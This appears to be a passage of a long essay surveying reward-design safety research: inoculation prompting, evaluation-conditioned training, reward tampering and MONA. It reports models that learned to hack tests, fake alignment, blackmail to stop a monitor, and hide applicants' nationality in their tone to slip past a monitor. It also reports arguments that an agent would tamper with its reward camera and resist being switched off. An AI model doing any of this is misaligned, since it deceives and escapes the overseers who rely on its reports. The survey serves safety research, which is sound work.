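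The calculation assumes that training on $u$ produces an AI whose preferences have that shape. An AI that learned to accept payments only because takeover attempts failed in training would earn the same rewards. Byrnes, replying to related proposals, distinguished designing a reward function from designing a motive. He added that if designers could write the right motive in code, they could put it directly into the AI's planner and skip the reinforcement learning.

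## Can training instructions change what a reward teaches?

A designer who can't specify the right motive in code can still choose the instructions a language model trains under. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever its Python function passes one visible test, which checks that an input of 3 gives 9. The model writes a function that returns 9 for every input. The reward strengthens cheating if the prompt asked for a function that squares numbers, but it strengthens following instructions if the prompt asked for code that works only on the visible test.

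*Inoculation prompting* uses this difference. During training, the designer tells the model to produce the unwanted behaviour that the reward favours, or says that the behaviour is allowed. The designer leaves this instruction out at deployment and expects the behaviour to be much rarer without it. The reward and the update rule stay the same, so the method suits designers who know their grader has weaknesses but can't get a better one.

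### What the instruction is supposed to change

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the training examples. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. One interpretation is that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour gives the model a generally bad character. An instruction might prevent this by giving the model another reason for the behaviour.

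Suppose a well-meaning assistant would cheat on 1% of ordinary programming tasks and a malicious one on 50%. Each cheat then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against malice, two cheats make malice the more likely explanation. But if the prompt asks for cheating, both assistants might cheat 90% of the time, and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 against malice. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the instruction "explains away" the apparent malice in this sense.

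No training algorithm carries out that calculation, so Tan and colleagues also describe the effect in terms of updates. In supervised training on example answers, the cross-entropy loss is higher for answers the model found less probable. A hack with a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt has a loss of 4.6, which falls to 0.5 if an instruction raises the probability to 60%. The model then has less to learn from the example, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general ways.

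They tested this with an instruction whose meaning the model first had to learn. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt was "You are Bob." In a second round of training, all the answers were in Spanish and capital letters. The Bob prompt protected the model against picking up Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. It had not done so before the first round. A similar prompt about Alice, whom the model associated with capitals, worked less well. The protection therefore seems to depend on what the model expects under a prompt, though not in a fully predictable way.

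### The first experiments

Two teams developed the method independently and published it under the same main title in October 2025. Tan and colleagues started with a toy example, in which they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capitals. Without inoculation, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish." and the test prompts did not, the model almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals.

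They then studied emergent misalignment, using examples of insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had trained on, even without the prompt.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained another Qwen model entirely on functions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. They think it learned from the bad examples how to write Python syntax and follow a request, without learning to cheat. Inoculation also reduced unwanted behaviour in three other tasks, which involved a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews,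 agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive replies on Reddit.

The prompts that worked best were usually those that had produced the most unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, the correlation between a prompt's effectiveness and the unwanted behaviour it had produced was 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions in the first place, so the measure was useless. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective. Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training in at least two of the tasks.

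The correlation supports a different explanation from the one some of the researchers began with. In a comment on a forum post also called *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project wrote that the original theory was that matching the instructions to the rewarded behaviour would keep the model obedient. The commenter now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training creates no pressure to strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

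### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

Both of these studies used supervised training on ready-made answers, so they do not show whether an instruction changes what a reward teaches. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested that in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise its design and results in *Shallow Beliefs*. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with tests they could cheat, and included hints about how to cheat in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

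According to that summary, the models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the system prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not become misaligned more broadly. This was the most reliable remedy Anthropic tried.

Later results are mixed. Jose and Stastny report that a team at the UK AI Security Institute built its own version of the experiment and found no measurable benefit from inoculation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites a study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking itself. It also cites Anthropic's risk reports as evidence that the company used the method in some of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

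Jose and Stastny did find a benefit. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. They did five training runs for each version of the prompt. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures. Eight were based on an AI judge's ratings of conversations staged by an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague so that the firm would expand the model's own role.

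In the five runs without inoculation, misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and the final scores were between 0.25 and 0.36. In the inoculated runs, the prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models cheated too, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

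Reward hacking may teach a model something narrower than a generally bad character. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model became willing to take seriously harmful actions in simulations when these could earn a high score. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving, so ordinary alignment tests would have missed most of the problem. The team recommends inoculation as one precaution among several, since any effort to prevent reward hacking is likely to miss some of it.

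### A stated belief did not protect the model

If inoculation works because the model treats cheating as acceptable, a designer might be able to teach that belief in advance and then train with ordinary prompts. Jose and Stastny used Claude models to help write roughly 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as compatible with being a good assistant and as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. They trained Llama on these documents, mixed with ordinary text, before reinforcement learning.

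The documents had the intended effect on the model's answers in every test. The answers described reward hacking favourably, stayed favourable in debates and under hostile prompts, and were less critical of the model's own cheating than the original model's were. But after reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, the model's four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than those of the models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents. The difference had a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible when comparing four runs with five.

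Some of this misalignment existed before the model learned to cheat, because training on the documents alone made it more likely to act against the monitoring system. Excluding the monitoring scenario did not change the conclusion. Inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning still helped the document-trained model, although one of them worked unreliably.

A general belief that cheating is acceptable is therefore not enough to stop misalignment from spreading, at least in the form these documents taught it. The result also fits poorly with the account based on surprise. The document-trained model learned to cheat faster, which suggests that cheating was less of a departure for it, yet its misalignment spread further.

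Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the documents had to override a link between cheating and misalignment that the model had already learned from ordinary text. To check whether documents can influence later training, they wrote another 19,000 documents that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, an association the original model did not have. After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgments much more often.

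It may also matter as much that an inoculation prompt is present at each update and absent afterwards, whereas the documents changed the model's behaviour everywhere and left nothing for the designer to remove. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It used one model, one set of tasks, and far less text than a developer might use to teach a model its principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, discusses inoculation prompting, and training on that larger scale could have a different effect.

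### Is it only dependence on the prompt?

If every training prompt began with the sentence "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise," a model that learned to cheat in training might cheat less without the sentence, simply because it had always been there when cheating earned a reward. In a test that left it out, the sentence could then look like a good inoculation prompt, although it has nothing to do with cheating.

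Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke raised this objection in February 2026. They repeated seven set-ups from the two original studies and added irrelevant prompts, including the one about Venus. In several set-ups, an irrelevant prompt suppressed the unwanted trait, and sometimes the wanted one too. They also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so the model could not rely on one exact wording. This often restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also brought back some of the unwanted one. They concluded that dependence on a fixed prompt explains part of the reported benefit in at least some cases, but they could not say how much. Each result came from a single training run.

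The content of the prompt matters a lot, and dependence on any fixed prompt cannot explain why. Tan and colleagues compared a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code with a nearly identical placebo that didn't mention them. Only the prompt that mentioned errors reduced emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that instructions such as to avoid the programming language C# protected much less well than instructions to cheat.

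The inoculated models in Tan and colleagues' study also kept writing insecure code without the prompt, while the wider misalignment largely disappeared. If the models had tied everything they learned to the prompt, both behaviours should have weakened. This evidence is not conclusive, though, because dependence on a prompt might reduce the spread to distant topics before it affects the behaviour the models practised directly.

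*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* offers a more direct test, using three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from around 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the bad trait did better than placebos. Some protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If the model had learned to misbehave only under that prompt, restoring it should have removed all the protection. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the task and the prompt.

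### When the behaviour comes back

The dispute about mechanism matters less to a designer who controls every prompt the model will see. But a public chatbot will receive prompts that resemble its training prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested inoculated models on such prompts, using three datasets of bad behaviour. The models looked aligned on the standard questions, but the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back. So did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. For example, an instruction to be honest could set off misbehaviour in a model trained under an instruction to lie.

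Training on bad examples can create such triggers even without inoculation. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. Asking for the answer as a Python string raised this to 25.0%. A designer who tests only with everyday questions could miss the problem with or without inoculation.

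Inoculation left less of this hidden misalignment when the model learned from answers it had written itself, known as *on-policy* training, or from examples that included reasoning. Neither change removed it completely, and both were tested on only one dataset, made up of obvious lies. The results are still encouraging for reinforcement learning, where models normally write their own answers and often reason first.

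A model that learns from its own answers may also be less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised training needed prompts that described the particular misbehaviour. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model produces its hacks under the prompt, so the prompt has already made them fairly probable. In supervised training the hacks come from elsewhere, and a general permission to cheat may barely raise the probability of a particular hack.

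Inoculation could also make deliberate misuse easier. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour. They suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

### A prompt that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes try to keep users from entering the trigger. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then train the model on bad examples with this token as the whole system prompt, along with clean examples under other prompts. Users can't produce the token by ordinary typing, and Africa and Holmes delete its numbers before deploying the model.

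They compared this with a similar method that used an English prompt, on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. One task taught the models to give reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English prompt, 32% of the answers from the Qwen model trained with it were misaligned, compared with 0.1% for the model trained with the new token. Across all the main tasks where the comparison was informative, the rates were 12–32% for models trained with the English prompt and at most 8% for those trained with the new token. With no trigger in the prompt, models trained by either method showed the unwanted trait to a similar extent.

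When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the trait returned, so training had hidden it without deleting it. Someone with access to the model's weights could also search for typed prompts with a similar effect, which worked to some extent on two of the three models. Another drawback was that the OLMo model, which was supposed to learn to include historical background in its answers, did so less often with the new token than with the English prompt.

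The method failed on harassment and on false agreement. In the false agreement task, a user proposes an answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. Qwen agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time after training with the token and 17.7% after training with the English prompt. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points to a more general difficulty with this task, which is that the model must reject the user's claim and give the right answer as well as stop agreeing. On a version of the task designed to block shortcuts, inoculation rarely led to genuine corrections.

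### Telling the learner how good the grader is

Inoculation is meant to stop what a model learns from a flawed reward from carrying over into its behaviour in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each training example with a description of the evaluator, so that the model can learn how the rewarded behaviour changes with the evaluator's weaknesses. When the model is in use, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training.

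The reward experiment used one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether it is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ measures how suggestible the evaluator is. In training, $s$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values are evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model that can't see $s$ gains nothing by checking the sum. If a label shows the model $s$, it does best by correcting the user when $s$ is below 1 and agreeing when $s$ is above 1. In the test, the label describes an evaluator with no suggestibility.

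The other experiment used supervised training and no reward. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on articles with a progressive or conservative slant, each labelled with its slant, and was then tested with the label "UNBIASED". The control with shuffled labels shows whether any label would help.

| Training | Even-handed political answers | Agreement with wrong sums |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 47.9% |
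| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments, but they recovered less than half of the even-handedness that the slanted articles had removed. The model that graded the political answers was also closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat that result as evidence only of the effect's direction. In the addition task, the lower half of the range already rewarded honest corrections, so the model had to extend a pattern it had practised rather than learn honesty from rewards that always favoured agreement.

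Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small proofs of concept, and they did not compare their method with inoculation. In the addition experiment, nine runs differed only in their random seed, but six models learned to respond strongly to the label while the other three kept agreeing with the user. A designer would therefore have to test each trained model with the strict label before relying on it.

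## What if the learner can influence its own reward?

Most of the learners described so far could exploit a loose rule or a careless grader, but could not rewrite the rule or cover the grader's camera. A more capable learner might be able to do both if it acts in the same world as the equipment that produces its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the learner could not tell from its past rewards that such tampering was wrong. The designer sends a high reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, but the learner may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

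### Two explanations of the same rewards

Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, with a number from 0 to 1. The box is always right, so the usual difficulty of measuring what people want doesn't arise. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

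The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera captures. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so both models fit all past rewards equally well.

The agent could find out which model is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the reward rises to 1, the distal model is wrong. Cohen expects the agent to then do whatever keeps a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible, including stopping people from removing the card.

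The test is worthwhile if its expected gain exceeds the reward the agent gives up to run it. Suppose the agent receives 0.6 per step from its ordinary work, gives the proximal model a 1% chance of being right, and has 10,000 steps left. Spending one step on the test means giving up 0.6. If the proximal model is right, the card provides an extra 0.4 on every remaining step, so the expected gain is about $0.01 \times 0.4 \times 10{,}000 = 40$. With only five steps left and a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected gain would be far less than 0.6.

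In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded, based on six assumptions, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

### The assumptions and the objections to them

The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's reason is that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, can do well only if it quickly guesses what earns reward and tests the guess. But training can also produce a policy that performs well without representing where reward comes from. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks but doubts it for agents that must work out new tasks as they go. Turner and Byrnes disagree about whether trained systems seek reward at all.

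The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, weighing the downsides of a test against the value of the answer. Cohen has designed an agent that does not plan this way, so such planning isn't inevitable. But he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that do, unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent it.

A strong initial bias towards the distal model would make the test pointless. A chess program probably has such a bias, since "I get a reward for winning" is far simpler than a model of the computer that records the win. But the proximal model adds little complexity for an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers. A designer could try to create the bias by covering the camera a few times in training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. But the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which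 the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen would like to see research on whether many such complications could make the agent ignore the proximal model.

The agent must be able to experiment without giving up much reward. A chess program with about 20 possible moves would struggle to design such an experiment, whereas an agent with many options could probably find one that sacrifices almost nothing. But Cohen expects people to switch off an agent that they catch interfering with its reward on a small scale, and an agent that foresaw this might decide that even one test was too risky.

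The argument assumes that the agent can take control of its reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* objects that this fails for a system with a restricted set of actions, but adds that internet access could make many complex actions available. One of the podcast's hosts asked why an agent wouldn't just edit a line of its own code, which should be much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied, without persuading the host, that the agent judges each action by its current model, in which only the number at the camera matters, and that editing its code would not increase that number.

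Finally, the agent must be able to beat people if they try to stop it. Towards AI compares this to playing Go against AlphaGo, which defeated the world's best players. The comparison suits an agent far beyond human ability, but it is less convincing for the weaker agents that would come first, because people start with control of the hardware and might catch an early attempt.

Several of these assumptions depend on how the designer builds the learner, so the designer may be able to make one of them false. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents, imitation, risk aversion and inferring the human's goal as possible remedies, and raise concerns about each.

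### Judging the future by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward *reward tampering*. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by editing its code, or with the information the function receives, as the card does.

In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is

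$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the right values are +1 for $\theta^{\text{diamond}}$ and −1 for $\theta^{\text{rock}}$. The program starts with values that reward rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the values. Two other squares let the agent switch either value between −1 and +1. A standard learner maximises the rewards it will receive, so it sets both values to +1 and collects everything. A diamond and a rock in the goal area then earn 2 points a step, though by the user's standard they are worth $1-1=0$.

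*Current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs, changes what the learner maximises. At step $k$, the agent predicts the future states $S_t$ and scores them all with the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\theta_t)$$

Switching a value no longer makes a plan look better, because the score uses the old value.

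This creates a new problem if the agent foresees that a different reward function would change its own later behaviour. An agent that currently values rocks would expect the user's correction to make it stop collecting them, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent plan as if it would always follow its current reward function, even though it will switch whenever the function changes. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, who stands directly below its starting square, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

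An agent that plans in this way has no incentive to influence its reward function, however capable it becomes. This result requires that the reward function score states of the world, not its own future versions, and that it affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. Because the agent has no interest in future versions of its reward function, it also won't protect the function from accidental damage.

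The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent the designer gets. Q-learning values a state by the best action available there, as if the agent will be free to take it. SARSA uses the action that actually comes next, so it can learn to anticipate interference. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the reward, while some versions of SARSA take them into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, a summary of that work by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, notes that some standard agents may ignore the possibility that a person will override their actions.

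None of this prevents the agent from using the card. A fixed function that receives its input from the camera still gives a high score when the image shows a 1. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw image. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its lens still needs to know where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see when the pictures come off, so the pictures don't raise a reward that depends on that knowledge. For this to work, the reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. The designer must also still find a good reward function.

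### Learning that the agent cannot bias

A learner that is uncertain about the right reward can prepare for future corrections, unlike an agent that ignores them. But if it learns the reward while acting, it may steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this steering.

Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because banking is the easier goal. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. The researchers call such a process *riggable*.

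A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the average reward function that it expects to learn. The child's process would be unriggable if all four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, because either parent would then say "banker" half the time. But the child would still have some influence in a family where the parents disagree, because the answer would depend on which parent it asks.

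A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about those facts. If $h$ is the history and $\mu$ a possible environment, the probability of a reward function $R$ must have the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The example meets this standard if the parents always agree. Asking then reveals which family the child is in but cannot change the right answer.

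Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make this change, though, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

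Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent must pursue the reward it would have learned under some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward and put it inside. If the reward is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put a note inside, but doing so doesn't change its goal.

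An experiment compared a standard agent with one that used this method in a small grid. Money lay one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father was one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The fixed policy was to go to the mother, so her answer defined the true reward. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent, true reward |
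|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows that its mother will say "banker", but it walks to her and back because the reward function is set only once it hears her answer. The walk lowers its total reward by 0.4 under either reward function. In the second row, it avoids both parents. As long as it hasn't asked, it counts the money at half value, $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$, although it knows that the answer would be "doctor". In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, even though his answer may differ from the mother's.

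Safeguards against the agent influencing its reward have to be in place before it starts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that an agent will almost certainly be able to rig a learning process that people can change while it runs, and that a designer who tells an agent to ask a parent must first define "parent" and "asking". Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with no way to bias the answer may still have a strong enough incentive to get it that it interrogates the user by force. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the robot tries to learn a reward that only the human knows, avoids biased learning in a similar way. But if the robot's model of the human is wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

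### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

A designer can also change which action the feedback is about. Normally the overseer scores the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the scoring also receives the corrupted score. In *decoupled approval*, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy, carries out one, and receives feedback on the other.

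Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the overseer gives at that step. With ordinary feedback, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Now suppose the agent independently draws two actions, each equally likely to be working or tampering, and executes one while the overseer scores the other. The executed action is tampering half the time, which raises the average score for either action by 5. Working then averages $1+5=6$ and tampering averages $0+5=5$, so the update favours working.

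Let $q$ be the action the overseer scores, $a$ the action the agent takes, $f(q)$ the honest score and $c(a)$ the corruption. A policy gradient method multiplies the score by $\nabla \log \pi(q)$. Because $a$ and $q$ are independent, the corruption contributes on average

$$E[c(a)]\; E[\nabla \log \pi(q)] = 0$$

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must always add up to 1.

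The corruption cancels out only if it raises every score equally. Suppose tampering instead makes the overseer give 10 to tampering and 0 to working. The average scores are then 5 for tampering and 0.5 for working, so the update favours tampering. The overseer also needs foresight, because it must judge an action whose results nobody will see.

### A short-sighted learner with a far-sighted overseer

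Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on the same kind of foresight but also change how far ahead the learner optimises. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the learner chooses

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The learner ignores all later rewards, as if its discount factor were 0. TAMER and COACH also learned from people without adding up later feedback, but MONA does this to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action earns nothing improper itself but sets up an undeserved reward later.

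MONA needs both short-sightedness and approval. A short-sighted learner has no reason to do anything that only helps later, such as walking down a corridor to a full bin, unless the overseer's approval rewards it now. If the learner plans ahead, it treats approval as one more future reward, and may do something now that will mislead the overseer later. Farquhar and colleagues prove with a causal diagram that a MONA learner has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards, while an ordinary learner has an incentive to influence all of them. MONA therefore removes the reason to prepare a future deception, but not the reason to mislead the overseer about the present step.

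MONA was tested in several environments, and in each comparison the ordinary learner and the MONA learner received the same feedback. In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed, and the score for the tests counted a tenth as much.

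Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. The total is $0.09+0.6=0.69$ with thorough tests and $0.09+1=1.09$ with trivial ones, so an ordinary learner gains by writing trivial tests. A MONA learner compares only 0.09 with 0.09 when it writes the tests, so it has no reason to change them.

In ten runs with each method, the ordinary learner learned to write simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more measured reward than the MONA learner but did worse on a separate set of 10 to 20 good tests per problem. The MONA learner also tried trivial tests during training but did not learn to prefer them. The prompt described the model as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and Farquhar and colleagues think this may have affected what it explored.

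In the second environment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

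Over five runs, both learners kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of 1, but the ordinary learner scored higher than anyone could without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, but for an English teacher with the same figures it stressed how little money was left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply, but the MONA learner's did not. The MONA learner reached roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality.

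This experiment tests short-sightedness more than approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary learner still encoded nationality in the tone instead of stating it, probably because the model already tended not to mention it.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode was supposed to end after one box, but it ended only if the camera saw the box go in. An agent could get both boxes into the hole by first blocking the camera with one of them. An honest route of 10 steps would earn 0.90, while a dishonest route of 30 steps would earn 1.70. The MONA agent did not block the camera, but agents that optimised over a long enough horizon did.

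A fourth environment gave no useful comparison between ordinary training and MONA. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and used their opening bids as signals, bidding 0.0001 to indicate a high limit and 0.01 to indicate a low one. But they always went back to competing. They also competed under MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for it to prevent.

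In the three successful tests, the ordinary learners also received approval and still cheated, so approval alone isn't enough. The tests are weaker evidence about realistic work, because Farquhar and colleagues built each environment to contain a particular hack and the language models took only two steps per episode.

### What MONA gives up

A short-sighted learner can do better than its overseer. Suppose an overseer usually leaves a hallway by the left door and gets a return of 6, but would get 8 if she went right. A learner that imitated her would go left, but if she can estimate both returns, her approval leads a MONA learner to go right. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the approval equals the return an expert would get after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If the approval reflects the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy.

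Now suppose that the left door also leads to a return of 12, but only through a later move that the overseer would never think of. She still values the left door at 6, so the learner goes right. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find the 12. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. In Go, the reward is exactly right, so avoiding such moves only makes the learner play worse. But if the reward is faulty, the 12 may be a hack, and the designer wants the learner to miss it.

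A designer can trade some safety for ability by letting the learner optimise over a few steps. In the camera grid, a longer horizon improved performance when the approval was noisy, but also made the learner more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors in the approval, there was some horizon at which the learner performed well without blocking the camera. A small change in horizon can sometimes have a large effect. In one small decision problem, looking two steps ahead instead of one changes what the agent earns from 91 to −91. A short-sighted agent can also find a multi-step hack if each step happens to earn a high reward.

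MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the learner could still write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer. The designer must also keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult with a very capable agent. A model may also have acquired goals elsewhere in its training that lead it to plan hacks that were never rewarded under MONA.

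In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They introduced MONA early to start exploring the trade-offs that systems far more capable than humans might require.

### How the overseer looks ahead

MONA can teach a useful step only if the overseer recognises in advance that it is useful. In the safest form of approval, the overseer judges whether a step would help her finish the task herself, which rules out any plan she could not carry out. In the experiments, the overseer instead judged how useful a step would be if the agent carried on, without observing what it did next. This allows more plans, because recognising a good plan is often easier than devising or executing one.

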